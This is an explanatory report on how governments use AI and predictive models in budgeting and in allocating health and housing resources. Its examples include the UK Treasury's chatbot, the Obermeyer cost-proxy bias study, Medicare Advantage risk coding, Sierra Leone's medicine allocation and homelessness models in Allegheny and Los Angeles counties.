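Darren Jones, the minister then in charge of the review, called the tool "HMT GPT", a name the Treasury also uses for its general internal chatbot. HM Treasury (2025) told Parliament in January 2025 that it had built HMT-GPT to support policymakers and was taking a similarly "modern, digital approach" to the spending review. In a September answer, HM Treasury (2025) said its language models could be used to draft, summarise and reword text. It also had a tool for finding information in a chosen set of documents.

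By June 2026, ministers, their political advisers and officials could all use the chatbot, which ran on Claude and ChatGPT, models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI (HM Treasury, 2026). The Treasury does not let them use the public versions for official work. Officials use AI alongside other evidence and their own judgement when drafting policy, but not when drafting legislation, according to an April answer (HM Treasury, 2026).

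None of these answers mentions a model proposing a department's budget, but using one to summarise can still influence a decision. If an official asks a model for a two-page summary of a 300-page bid, the model determines which of the department's arguments most readers will see.

### Russia's "second opinion"

In RIA Novosti's *Силуанов рассказал, как Минфин использует ИИ при подготовке бюджета* (2026), Russia's finance minister, Anton Siluanov, calls AI a "prompter" that can suggest how to distribute spending between budget lines and how to bring the public finances under control. He says the specialist responsible makes the final decision.

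The uses the ministry has described more precisely are more modest. It had earlier automated part of the work of assigning classification codes to planned activities, according to Lenta.ru's *Силуанов рассказал о помощи искусственного интеллекта при работе над бюджетом* (2026). Expert's *Антон Силуанов* reports that a deputy minister, Nikolai Begchin, said the ministry also uses AI to forecast revenue and to examine other ministries' applications for new spending lines. In Russian budgeting, such a line labels what money is for, so approving one does not necessarily determine its funding.

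Russia's finance minister, Anton Siluanov, wants his ministry to make full use of AI in its main activities by the next budget cycle. The plans include using AI to analyse state support measures and to give a second opinion. At a planning session, the bank Sber presented work on systems in which several AI agents share more complex budget tasks.

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent. If an official writes down a figure before seeing the model's, a large difference between the two is a good reason to look again. An official who sees the model's figure first may only adjust it a little. A model trained on the ministry's own past budgets would also tend to produce figures close to the ministry's own. Russian officials have not explained how they will deal with either problem, and the evidence that the system gives useful advice comes largely from their own statements.

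### Could ChatGPT predict the 2025 spending review?

In June 2025 Sky News, a British broadcaster, asked ChatGPT to write the coming spending review and work out which departments would gain and lose. Its journalists used the "deep research" function, which searches for sources and writes a long report. They gave it Treasury documents, ministers' statements and reports by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute specialising in public finances, according to a copy of Sky's story published by Gold Radio (2025). Newsio's *Did ChatGPT get the spending review right?* describes the Treasury material, which included the spring statement, past spending reviews and the "main estimates", the detailed spending plans that departments put to Parliament.

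Sky ran the test ten days before the review, when several departments had not yet agreed their budgets. The table compares the projection with Sky's later verdict. For health and housing, it also compares the projection with the Treasury's real-terms growth rates from 2025-26.

| Department | ChatGPT's projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Up | One of the two biggest winners |
| Health | Up by slightly more than 3% | One of the two biggest winners, with day-to-day spending up 2.8% a year |
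| Foreign Office | Down, with large cuts to aid | The biggest loser |
| Home Office | Down | Sky counted this as broadly right |
| Education | Down | Received more than projected |
| Housing | Up | Day-to-day spending down 1.4% a year, capital flat |
| Transport | Up | Not among the successes that Sky listed |

Sky measured gains and losses against the current year's budget. By that standard the housing projection was wrong, at least for the ministry's budget excluding its main grant to councils. But ministers also announced the affordable homes programme, so anyone who took "housing" to mean grants for new homes could reasonably call the projection right.

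Transport is harder to score. Sky's political team thought Reeves would put capital into transport projects in the north of England. The Treasury then changed how it accounted for "mega projects", a change Newsio says AI could not have anticipated. The transport budget pays for some of the country's largest projects, including the HS2 railway, so its total may depend as much on the accounting as on what ministers wanted to build.

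In an interview, Jones called the projection "pretty good" and gave it an off-the-cuff score of 70%, without giving a method for calculating it. When asked whether 70% was good enough for government, Jones said the Treasury had its own AI to help bring together information from across government.

The score also needs a baseline. The government had already announced that it would cut aid to pay for defence, and health was a well-known Labour priority. Sky's sources expected about 3% for health before ChatGPT produced nearly the same figure. ChatGPT also had the Institute for Fiscal Studies' projections to work from. A more informative test would measure how much closer ChatGPT came to the final budgets than those projections did, or than a rule that gave every department its previous share.

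Today's models are much stronger than the one Sky used, whose training data ended in October 2023. They can work through far more material and check their own calculations, so a repeat in 2027 would probably get closer to the real figures. It might even help a department guess how the Treasury would respond to its bid.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model could set budgets well. Suppose ministers regularly spend too little on repairing hospitals because voters notice new buildings more. Sky would mark a model correct for predicting this underspending and wrong for proposing more repairs, even though the repairs would prevent more harm.

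### What evidence is there that the tools help?

The best-supported benefit is speed. During debates on France's 2024 budget, the finance ministry used a language model to summarise 94% of 5,400 proposed amendments in ten minutes, according to the OECD. Between 5% and 10% of the results contained errors, which would be roughly 250 to 500 summaries. That error rate may be acceptable if officials use the summaries to decide which amendments to read first, but not if they read the summaries instead of the amendments.

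One expert in Korea's research review said that the work went much faster with AI, and that the year before they had got back to their lodgings as late as 2 a.m. This is believable, but it is one user's account, given at an event where the ministry was presenting the system. Britain's infrastructure authority, NISTA, says its AI tool Scout halves the time teams need to prepare for reviews of government projects. NISTA helped create the tool, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

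Officials who test a tool should also compare it with the way they worked before. The Treasury did this with software that sorts incoming emails. The Independent reported that the software was right only about 70% of the time, but officials said this was as good as existing methods or better. That error rate matters less when staff still write and approve the replies than it would if the software chose which housing bids to reject.

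The Korean announcements do not give the figures that would help show how well AI finds overlapping programmes: how many matches officials confirmed, how many were false alarms and how much money the government saved as a result. Programmes with similar descriptions may serve different people. A grant to remove damp and a grant to install wheelchair ramps both pay for "home improvements to protect health", but merging them would not necessarily save money.

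An assistant that can read ten years of files should help officials find out what their predecessors decided and why, especially when staff change jobs often. But most of these files record requests, approvals and internal opinions. The assistant will therefore be better at explaining how a programme got funded than at judging whether it merited the money, unless the ministry adds good evidence of what the programmes achieved.

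Few governments seem to be collecting better evidence. The OECD found that only 10 of 36 countries reported measuring any effects of their AI tools, although half said that evidence of possible savings influenced their decisions to adopt them. Its budget specialists called the available assessments of AI in public finance "often anecdotal". Australia's Treasury did formally evaluate a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Its *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* set out to study, among other things, staff productivity, efficiency and effects on employees. These are sensible measures for an office tool, but good results would not show that the Treasury was spending public money better.

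The UK's 2027 spending review could provide a more direct test, although the government's published plans are mainly about efficiency. The Treasury has appointed private-sector experts to advise on spreading successful uses of AI between departments, and their work will feed into the search for efficiencies before the review, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use*. LBC reported Healey as saying that the priorities in a ten-year plan for Britain will frame the review, and that judgements about funding will follow.

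The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, proposes going further in *Reimagining the Spending Review*. It wants departments to write and submit their bids through a shared online tool. Later versions would use AI to advise on the strength of a bid and detect duplication. That would bring AI closer to recommending how Britain divides its money, because a department might rewrite or drop a low-rated bid before any minister saw it.

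## What data would a model need, and what do the records leave out?

An AI that rated departments' bids, as the Tony Blair Institute proposes, would need more than the bids. To judge a health bid, it would need data on how ill people are, what care they already receive, what that care costs and whether it helps them. For a housing bid, it would need to know who lives with whom, who has no home, what rents people pay, and what land and building work cost. England has some data on all of these. But public bodies gather much of it while running and paying for services, so it mostly describes people those services have already reached.

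| What a model needs | Main English records | How quickly they arrive | Who or what they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | Diagnoses in GP and hospital records | Weeks or months | People who never see a doctor |
| Use of services | Hospital appointments, admissions and waiting lists | Monthly | Care that people needed but never asked for |
| Health costs | Hospitals' yearly returns of average costs | Months after the year ends | The cost of treating one more patient |
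| Health outcomes | Deaths, and questionnaires before and after hip and knee replacements | Weeks for most deaths, months for questionnaires | Most changes in pain or disability |
| Households | A census every ten years, with sample surveys in between | Over a year for census results | Adults who would live separately if they could afford to |
| Homelessness | People who ask councils for help, and a count of rough sleepers on one autumn night | Quarterly and yearly | People on friends' sofas who never contact the council |
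| Rents | Official estimates for each council area | Monthly | The difference between old tenancies and new ones |
| Land and building costs | Property sales, builders' tenders and grant records | Irregularly | Private builders' costs, and the price of land nobody has sold |

Some of these records arrive quickly enough for a yearly budget, but others are badly out of date by the time anyone uses them. The last census was in March 2021, during the pandemic, when some young adults had moved back in with their parents, and the next is due in 2031.

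The cost figures have a different weakness. Most are averages, so a hospital's figure for a hip replacement includes a share of the building and the managers' salaries. One more operation might cost much less if an existing operating theatre has spare time, or much more if the hospital has to build a new one. Housing costs also depend on the government's own decisions, since a large building programme can push up land prices and bricklayers' wages.

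Public bodies can bid against each other for short-term accommodation. *The OVfM report* (2025), the final report of the Treasury's temporary Office for Value for Money, describes steeply rising costs and poor coordination between departments and councils in buying it. If a model used only one council's records, they would show the price rising but not who else was trying to rent the same rooms. Ministers have promised to review homelessness services, including how public bodies buy temporary accommodation, before the 2027 spending review.

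### People who leave no record

Unmet need is the hardest of these gaps to fill. Two towns could each have 1,000 diabetic residents, of whom doctors have diagnosed 900 in the first town and only 600 in the second, where appointments are harder to get. A model that shared out diabetes money by diagnoses would give the first town 60% and the second 40%. The second town could then afford fewer clinics and would probably go on diagnosing fewer people, so next year's data would appear to confirm that it needed less.

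Ten more years of the same records would not correct this bias, because the figures are wrong in the same direction every year. More data reduces only random errors, which tend to cancel out. NHS England tries to compensate for the bias by giving weight to avoidable deaths.

Surveys that test people's health are better than medical records for finding undiagnosed illness. For the Health Survey for England, nurses have taken blood pressure readings and blood samples from randomly chosen adults, including some who did not know they were ill. This gives a reasonable national estimate of undiagnosed illness. But the survey covers several thousand people a year, too few to produce a figure for every town, and interviewers visit private homes, so it misses people sleeping rough.

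In housing, it isn't even clear what to count. The English Housing Survey has asked a sample of households whether they include an adult who cannot afford to move out, which helps to find people whom household counts miss. But how many of these adults would move out depends on the price: many would if a home cost £600 a month, but most would stay where they are if it cost £1,200. A survey can't settle which of them need a home and which would merely like one, so someone has to decide.

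### When cost stands in for illness

Health organisations often use spending as a proxy for illness, because illness is hard to measure and spending is easy. The best-known study of what can go wrong is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It examined commercial software that a large American teaching hospital used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health organisations applied such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

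The software used a year of insurance claims to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. Patients scoring in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings, so they could compare the scores with actual illness. Outsiders can rarely do this with commercial software.

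At the score that guaranteed a place, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, so software that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were. Because all the patients had insurance, the researchers suggested other reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination.

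Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%, but the simulation used illnesses from the year the software was meant to predict, which a real model would not have.

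In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three models of their own on the same data, changing only what each model was trained to predict. The table shows whom each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
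| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each target is defensible, and each model predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. But switching the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. A budget official who chose a target on technical grounds would also be choosing who got the care, perhaps without noticing.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if staff had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had picked those with the most predicted illness.

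The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost. By their measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores under the old target. The new target cut that difference by 84%, to 7,758.

All this concerns software from more than a decade ago, so it doesn't show how today's products behave. But the underlying problem is more complicated than a badly chosen target. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost, using an artificial version of the patient data that Obermeyer's team had released to protect privacy. One used all 150 available facts about each patient, including past spending, age, sex and race, and the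 other used only the 128 that described current health.

The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, regardless of how many places the programme had. It also selected more Black patients. The extra information improved the larger model's cost predictions but made it worse at finding illness.

If two patients have identical diagnoses but one spent far more on care last year, that patient will probably spend more next year too, but may be no sicker. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general rule for simple models that use a proxy (here, spending) in place of the real outcome (sickness). Analysts should leave out a fact if, among otherwise similar people, it is linked to the proxy but is either unrelated to the real outcome or linked to it in the opposite direction. Analysts usually turn to a proxy because they have no data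 on the real outcome, so they have to apply the rule partly by guesswork.

Adding variables to NHS England's hospital model could do similar harm, because analysts fitted the model to past costs. They adjust for supply variables, which reduces the risk, but only from influences they have recognised.

### Who needs help and who would benefit from it

The hospital wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most from extra care, but it could not have identified them from even a perfect measure of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs, and so replace a question about a programme's effect with an easier one about predicting illness.

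The assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a care board can pay for nurses to visit 1,000 people at home, at £500 each. A model sorts local people into three groups by their risk of going into hospital, and its predictions are exactly right.

| Risk group (1,000 people in each) | Admitted without visits | Admitted with visits | Admissions prevented | Cost per admission prevented |
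|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 600 | 590 | 10 | £50,000 |
| Middle | 300 | 200 | 100 | £5,000 |
| Lowest | 50 | 30 | 20 | £25,000 |

The highest-risk group gains least, perhaps because their illnesses are too advanced for a visiting nurse to help much. If the board followed the risk score, it would prevent 10 admissions when it could have prevented 100. Checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because the model predicts only the first column of figures. The board might still want to visit the sickest people, to comfort them or because they are worst off, but it should know that this would prevent 90 fewer admissions.

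Councils that try to prevent homelessness could make the same error. The family most likely to lose its home may have a landlord who is selling up, and nothing the council offers will change that. A family at lower risk might keep its tenancy if somebody paid off £800 of arrears.

Records cannot show how the same person would fare both with and without the visits, because each person either gets them or does not. A randomised trial gets round this by using chance to decide who gets the visits. The two groups then start out alike on average, and if enough people take part, a clear difference between them later is probably due to the visits. The result is most reliable for the programme and place that researchers tested. For example, if all 36 care boards copied a successful programme at once, they might not find enough nurses.

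Where a trial is impossible, researchers look for situations that resemble one. If a council gives repair grants to households that score 50 points or more, households with 49 and 50 points are probably very similar, and comparing them gives a fair idea of the grant's effect on people near the cut-off. This is much harder for whole budgets, because there are only 36 boards, they differ in dozens of ways, and chance could easily hide the effect of an extra half a percentage point of funding.

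Machine learning can help with this task if analysts design it to estimate effects. Rehill and Biddle (2023) discuss one popular method, the causal forest, in *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods*. An analyst first fits two ordinary prediction models, one for people's outcomes and one for their chances of getting the programme, to help adjust for differences between those who got it and those who did not. The method then builds many decision trees, which split people by characteristics such as age or diagnosis to find groups for whom the programme works better or worse. Combining the trees gives an estimated benefit for each kind of person, and a further step can turn these estimates into a rule for allocating limited places.

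Unless somebody allocated the programme at random, this works only if the records cover everything important that influenced both who got it and how they fared. Suppose nurses preferred to visit patients who seemed determined to recover, and nobody wrote that down. The model's estimate of the visits' effect would then include recoveries that would have happened anyway. Rehill and Biddle call the judgement about whether the data can support such an estimate "ultimately an educated guess". They think these models should usually inform officials' decisions rather than make them, partly because a model can only choose among the policies it is given.

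### How much spending has been evaluated?

A model that advised on a national budget would need estimates of this kind for thousands of programmes, which the UK government does not have. The latest figures come from the *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025) by the Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. The unit examined the evaluation plans for 227 of the government's largest and most complex projects, including hospitals and housing, and judged that 34% of the projects had robust plans. These projects accounted for £378 billion of the £834 billion total cost, or 45%.

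The figure was only 8% in 2019, so this is a real improvement. In a presentation on the task force's work, Moore (2025) partly credits the review itself, presumably because departments improved their plans when asked to share them.

However, many of these planned evaluations will not report for years, and some will not establish whether the project worked. Only 17% of projects had a robust plan for judging value for money, which is what a budget model would most need. Coverage also varies widely, from 68% of infrastructure and construction projects to 2% of military ones, so a model that relied on this evidence would have far more information about some departments than others. It might mark down a bid for a good project because evidence was lacking, or favour whichever department employed more evaluators.

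The gaps exist because some teams started planning too late to collect data from before the project began, and because some senior staff regarded evaluation as a "luxury".

The 34% was still the current figure in June 2026, when the Evaluation Task Force (2026) published a strategy describing the amount, consistency and quality of evaluation across government as insufficient. The list of major projects has since changed and, according to the Evaluation Task Force's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026), now contains 213 projects with a lifetime cost of £996.3 billion. The same report says the next full review is due by March 2028. That is probably too late to help with the 2027 spending review. These figures also cover only projects, while most of the health budget pays for routine care.

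The government's public register lists more than 2,000 evaluations, although some are planned or unfinished. The task force also supported research by the Centre for Homelessness Impact, which identified programmes that improved care leavers' chances of avoiding homelessness. A language model could quickly read the whole register and find the studies relevant to a bid, which would help an official who has a week to assess it. The model could not supply results for programmes that nobody has studied.

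### What happens when payments follow the records

Records can also become less reliable because money depends on them. The clearest case is Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public health insurance for older people, which covered about 55% of those eligible in 2025. The government pays insurers a fixed amount for each member, with more for sicker members, because insurers would otherwise lose money on anyone with a serious illness.

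The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) outlines the formula, which starts with a risk score. In simplified form:

risk score = factors for age, sex and similar facts + factors for recorded illnesses

payment = base rate × risk score ÷ normalisation factor × (1 − coding adjustment)

The normalisation factor allows for the growth of average scores in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. The coding adjustment, 5.9% in 2026, allows for the fact that insurers tend to record more diagnoses. Suppose the base rate is $12,000 a year, the normalisation factor is 1, and an insurer finds another illness in a patient's notes, which adds 0.1 to the patient's score. The insurer then receives about $1,130 more a year, whether or not the patient needs more treatment.

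MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that the risk scores of insurers' members will be about 10% higher in 2026 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. Some of the difference comes from insurers recording real illnesses that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out, and some comes from fraud, but MedPAC cannot fully separate the causes.

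MedPAC estimates that in 2026 the government will pay private Medicare plans $76 billion (14%) more than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. Heavier recording of diagnoses accounts for $22 billion of this. Another $57 billion comes from what MedPAC calls favourable selection, which means that people whose costs the payment formula overestimates are more likely to join private plans. Other factors reduce the total by about $3 billion. The government could therefore overpay heavily even if nobody gamed the formula, if people whose costs it overestimated kept joining private plans.

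The flat 5.9% coding adjustment is a poor remedy because insurers differ so much in how they record diagnoses. An insurer whose scores are 10% too high still has scores about 4% too high after the cut. One that records diagnoses just as traditional Medicare does loses 5.9%, which gives it a good reason to start recording more. In 2024, eight insurers had scores more than 20% above the traditional Medicare level, while 16% of members were in plans where the excess was smaller than the adjustment.

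Insurers dispute these estimates. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis that puts the difference in recording at 1.5–2%. The analysis is by leaders of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme. Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* (2026) also reports criticism of MedPAC's methods. The industry has an interest in a low figure, but CMS pays the bills, so its analysis deserves weight. Even without the $22 billion attributed to recording, MedPAC's estimate of the excess would be $54 billion.

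CMS's *RFI Now Open for Comments on Potential Improvements to Medicare Advantage* (2025) invited ideas for reforming the payment system. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, the agency asked whether to test AI, machine learning or "inferred" models as alternatives to the present formula. CMS did not commit to using AI.

The actuaries were open to a test but saw a new risk. If a model estimated illness partly from the treatment people received, insurers could gain by providing unnecessary treatment. That might be worse than unnecessary diagnoses, which do the patient little physical harm. The actuaries also wanted enough documentation for outsiders to check the model. A complicated machine-learning system would be harder to check than a published list of factors.

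In January 2026, CMS (2026) proposed a simpler change for 2027, which was to stop counting diagnoses that insurers add from reviews of patients' notes without linking them to a particular appointment. It also proposed updating the data behind the formula from 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending to 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending.

English budgets could have the same problem. When hospitals recorded more diagnoses, NHS money shifted towards London without anyone having to cheat. If ministers paid councils according to how many homeless people they recorded, councils would have a reason to record every doubtful case. Judging councils by how far homelessness had fallen might instead tempt staff to turn people away before opening a file. A model trained before either policy would learn from records made under different incentives, so its forecasts could go wrong as soon as the government used them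 to allocate money.

### Can better data repair the faults?

Some of these faults can be fixed. The manufacturer of the American hospital software removed most of the measured bias by changing what the software predicted, without inventing a new kind of algorithm. CMS phased in a new risk model for Medicare Advantage between 2024 and 2026, and MedPAC thinks this reduced the gap in recorded illness by 2.9 percentage points each year. That is the main reason its estimate of the excess payment fell from 20% for 2025 to 14% for 2026.

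Governments could do much more to fill the gaps in their records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the real outcome for a small group when measuring it for everyone would cost too much. The NHS could test a few thousand randomly chosen residents in places with suspiciously few diagnoses, and use the results to correct the estimates for similar places. Councils and the NHS could link housing and health records, with privacy safeguards, to find out whether repairing damp homes reduces hospital admissions. At present, the council pays for the repairs and any savings appear in the NHS's accounts. The Evaluation Task Force plans to attach evaluation conditions to departments' 2027 budgets, which should produce better evidence for the spending review after that.

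Corrections have to be updated, though, because people adapt to them. When Medicare introduced a new risk model, insurers changed their bids and kept the government payments that fund extra benefits at a record level. Corrections also require a second measurement to compare with the first. Obermeyer's team found the bias because the hospital had kept blood tests as well as bills. A finance ministry that held only spending records could not make that comparison.

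## Where has machine allocation in health and housing been tested, and did it help?

Some of the strongest evidence comes from Sierra Leone, where software divided a fixed stock of medicines between clinics in five randomly chosen districts. Patients in those districts received about 19% more of those medicines than they otherwise would have. In Greece in 2020, a system that chose which travellers to test for Covid found nearly twice as many infections as random testing would have. The evidence in housing is weaker. Two American counties use models to choose whom to help. The models predict homelessness moderately well, but Los Angeles County's trial of whether the help works will not have results until 2027.

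### Medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone gives free health care to pregnant women and children under five. A national agency sends medicines, mostly donated, to public clinics once a quarter. Before 2023 it used a spreadsheet to divide them among 16 districts, and district pharmacists then shared out what their district received. Agency officials estimated that about 42% of clinics' requests went unmet. Requests went unmet even when the country had enough medicine, because some clinics ran out while others had stock that expired.

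*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the agency now uses. It first predicts how much of each product each clinic will need. Clinics had recorded monthly use only since 2020, so for the first allocation the developers had at most 37 figures for each product at each clinic, too few to fit a separate model for every combination. They instead trained one model on all medicines and another on all medical supplies, so that patterns from clinics with good records could improve forecasts for clinics with poor ones. Both models are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

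A clinic that runs out of a medicine stops recording use of it, so its records understate its need, much as NHS records understate the needs of people who never saw a doctor. Records are also patchier in poorer areas. The developers therefore pulled the forecasts for clinics with poor data towards a simpler estimate, based on the nearby population in census and satellite data. They also gave more weight in training to clinics likely to run short, since a wrong forecast does little harm at a clinic with plenty in stock.

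The software then looks for the way to divide the stock that leaves the smallest expected shortage across all the clinics. For this it needs a range of possible demand for each clinic, not just an average. Suppose clinic A always needs 50 packs of a drug and clinic B is equally likely to need 20 or 100. B needs more on average, so an official with 100 packs might send 45 to A and 55 to B. Sending 50 to each is better, because A's patients would certainly use the five extra packs, while B's patients have only an even chance of needing them.

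At the end of the quarter, clinics report what they gave to patients, and the software retrains on the new figures before the next allocation.

The government first used the system in May 2023, in the first five districts of a randomised schedule. It had already fixed the amounts for the other 11 districts, so the software could not give the five more medicine by taking it from the rest. Officials could override any figure but seldom did. Scores for how closely the actual allocations matched the software's ranged from 0.89 to 1, where 1 means they were identical.

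Chung and colleagues compared 312 clinics and hospitals in the five districts with 746 elsewhere. They weighted the comparison group so that its earlier trend matched, then measured how far the two groups diverged after the software was introduced. The 19% figure comes from this comparison. Based on the paper's standard error, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 34%, and with only five districts, a local event could have distorted the result. However, the researchers also found a 21% increase when they compared nearby facilities on opposite sides of a district border, and an 18% increase when they used 25 products that the software did not allocate as the comparison.

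These are good results for a system that costs $30 a month in server fees. However, they measure the medicines patients received, not illness or deaths, and the team that built the system also evaluated it. Medicine use rose by 36% at larger facilities and by 32% at facilities that had run out of something before, but smaller clinics showed no clear improvement. On a field visit, the researchers found one small health post closed for two days in a row, when better allocation of medicines could not have helped its patients.

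The developers designed the software to minimise the total shortage of medicines, rather than the number of clinics that run out of one. Software that minimised the number of clinics running out could send nothing to a few busy hospitals and use their share to keep every small clinic well stocked. With the developers' objective, the number of clinics running out did not clearly fall. The government has since extended the system to the whole country, where it covers an estimated 2 million women and children.

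### Covid tests at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece wanted tourists back but could not test them all. Before arriving, travellers filled in a form saying where they were departing from and which other countries they had recently stayed in, and received a QR code. Border staff used the code to send them for a test or let them through, according to *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic*.

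*Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, describes a system called Eva that chose which travellers to test. It was designed to find as many infected travellers without symptoms as possible and to keep reliable estimates of how common infection was. Eva grouped travellers by country, region, age and sex, and used recent test results to estimate the infection rate in each group. It then allocated the day's limited tests and used the new results to update the estimates.

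The two goals conflict in the short run. If Greece had tested only travellers from places with high known infection rates, it would have learned nothing about an outbreak starting somewhere else. Eva therefore reserved some tests for groups it had little data on. Statisticians call this kind of method a bandit algorithm, after the gambler's problem of whether to keep playing the slot machine that has paid best so far or try another. It addresses the problem of missing records by spending part of the budget to learn about people whom past decisions overlooked.

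Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on countries' published Covid statistics, according to Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021). These figures are estimates because Greece did not run the other schemes alongside Eva.

The advantage over published statistics is probably a better measure of Eva's value, since any sensible government would have used them. The number of tests also limited how many infected travellers Eva could find. According to Medical Xpress (2021), about 17% of the roughly 41,830 households that arrived each day were tested. Random tests at that rate would find about 17% of infected arrivals. If Eva's advantage over random testing held throughout, it would have found around 31%, and most infected travellers would still have entered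 the country.

### Who gets a home in Allegheny County?

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has too few places in its housing programmes for everyone who applies. Since August 2020 its staff have used a model to help decide who gets one. The model replaced the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that asks homeless people about matters such as drug use, self-harm and past arrests. The model uses records the county already holds on shelter stays, jail, health care, child welfare and benefits to give each applicant a score from 1 to 10.

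The original version predicted three events over the following year: a stay in hospital for mental illness, at least four visits to an emergency room, and a spell in jail. In 2024 the county began an update that added a fourth, further homelessness. The table, from Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), compares the two versions. The accuracy figure is the chance that a person who later experienced the event had a higher score than a person who did not, so random guessing would achieve 0.5.

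| Event within a year | How common it was | Accuracy before update | Accuracy after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in hospital for mental illness | 12% | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Four or more emergency visits | 24% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Jail | 16% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Homelessness | 32% | 0.54 | 0.68 |

For several years, the tool that helped to ration homes was barely better than chance at identifying who would be homeless without one, because its designers had left homelessness out of its objective. In the new version, homelessness counts for half of the score and each of the other events for a sixth. Among people who would have scored 10 on the new version, 58% used a shelter or had contact with street outreach workers within a year.

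The new weights would also change who gets housed. Women make up 30% of the single people who score 10 under the old version and 23% under the new one, because men in the data were more likely to be homeless a year later. Among high-scoring families, the share headed by a woman falls from 83% to 71%. The county concludes that the update does not substantially shift the allocation of resources. That seems reasonable for race, where the proportions barely change, but may not be for single women.

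Retraining the model posed a problem that Sierra Leone's developers did not have, because the county had been giving homes to people with high scores, and a person with a home is less likely to return to a shelter. A model trained on everybody's later records might therefore have rated the riskiest applicants as low risk. The county trained it only on people who had not received housing, and gave extra weight to those who most resembled the people who had. This should work if the county's records capture the main reasons staff housed one person and not another.

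None of these figures measure whether homeless people are better off because of the tool. The county argues that its housing programmes almost eliminate the risk of future homelessness. If so, a home reduces that risk most for the people most likely to be homeless, and predicting risk comes close to estimating benefit. It is less obvious that a home would also do most to reduce jail and hospital stays for the people most likely to have them.

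A newer model in Allegheny predicts who will stay in a shelter for a long time. Somewhat more than 40% of the people it rates at highest risk do have an extended stay. The median stay is about two weeks, and fewer than 10% of people are still in a shelter a year later, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2026). Housing somebody who would have left after two weeks saves at most 14 nights in a shelter. The department's *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* estimates that giving homes to the people with the longest predicted stays would prevent 120% more shelter days than the current federal criteria do. This is a projection from past records, and a trial might well find a smaller gain, especially if some of these people turned out to be hard to house.

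### Los Angeles County's trial

Since 2021, Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit has used a model to find people at high risk of losing their homes among those who already use county services. The California Policy Lab at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built the model. Staff contact the people it identifies and offer them support and money. In a statement, Los Angeles County (2025) said the financial help averaged $6,469 per household.

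The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that 24% of the people the model rated as high-risk became homeless, compared with 7% of everyone in the data. That is a useful improvement, but about three-quarters of the high-risk group would have kept their homes anyway.

In early results, California Policy Lab's *New Report* found that people who enrolled were 71% less likely to enter a shelter or have contact with street outreach teams within 18 months than similar people who did not enroll. The study compared 335 people who joined during a pilot with 1,285 who were eligible but did not take part, according to Wave Publication's *Los Angeles homelessness prevention program shows mixed results in early study*. People who answer a call from the county and complete the paperwork may be less likely to become homeless, even without the program, than people whose phones have been cut off. The California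 Policy Lab acknowledges that its methods were limited.

The trial should be much more reliable. The programme cannot take everyone, so since February 2023 staff have chosen at random whom to contact, according to a presentation by California Policy Lab (2024). Random selection is a fair way to ration places and a good way to learn whether the programme helps.

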